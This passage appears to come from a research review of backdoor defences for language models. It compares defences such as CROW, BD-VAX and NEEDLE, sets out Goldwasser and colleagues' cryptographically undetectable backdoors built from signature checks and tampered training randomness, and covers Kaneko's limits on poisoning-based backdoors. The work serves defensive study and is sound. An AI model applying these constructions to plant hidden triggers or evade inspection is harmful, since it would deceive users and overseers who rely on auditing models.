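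*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compares defences against six backdoor attacks on two 4-billion-parameter models. The table shows average attack success rates. CROW trains neighbouring layers to have similar activations, while BD-VAX compares the suspect model with versions the defender has backdoored.

| Defence | Needs the trigger | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
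| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

CROW's good result on Gemma came with a 15% relative loss of general ability. NEEDLE estimates the direction in which the trigger shifts the activations and edits the weights to remove it, so its success supports BEEAR's observation of a shared shift. But this direction overlaps with directions involved in refusing harmful requests. In one test on Gemma, removing it without protecting those directions raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. The comparison did not include LAT or BEEAR, so it doesn't show how reliable they are against these attacks.

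### Triggers that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be found by any efficient search. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. Someone who can only query the original and backdoored classifiers can't find an input on which they differ without breaking the signature scheme.

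Adversarial training on inputs would therefore miss this backdoor. A shared perturbation like I-BAU's would not help either, because even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't construct a new one without the key.

Perturbing activations could avoid this obstacle, because the guarantee doesn't cover a defender who has the weights. Such a defender could trigger the bad behaviour without a signature by changing the internal value that records whether the signature is valid. Removing the backdoor might still be difficult, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based backdoors can persist through gradient-based fine-tuning.

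Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, for simple networks built on random features, also withstands inspection of the weights. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting network from one without a backdoor, even with access to its weights and training data. No efficient search through activations can therefore reliably expose the backdoor in these networks. Whether the same attack works with other common training methods remains an open question in their paper.

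The undetectability result also limits robustness certification. If normal training produced a perfectly robust classifier, an attacker could use an undetectable backdoor to produce one that has an adversarial example near every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish the two. So no efficient test could certify the robust classifier and reject the backdoored one.

A defender might still remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a way to neutralise it by adding random noise to every input, as in randomised smoothing. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large the trigger's changes to the input can be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design a trigger that survives it.

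These constructions give the attacker control over the training randomness or the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples can't achieve the same secrecy. The backdoor works only if the model learns the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attack fails too.

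Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not removing the backdoor. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which might come from red-teaming or from investigating a past attack.
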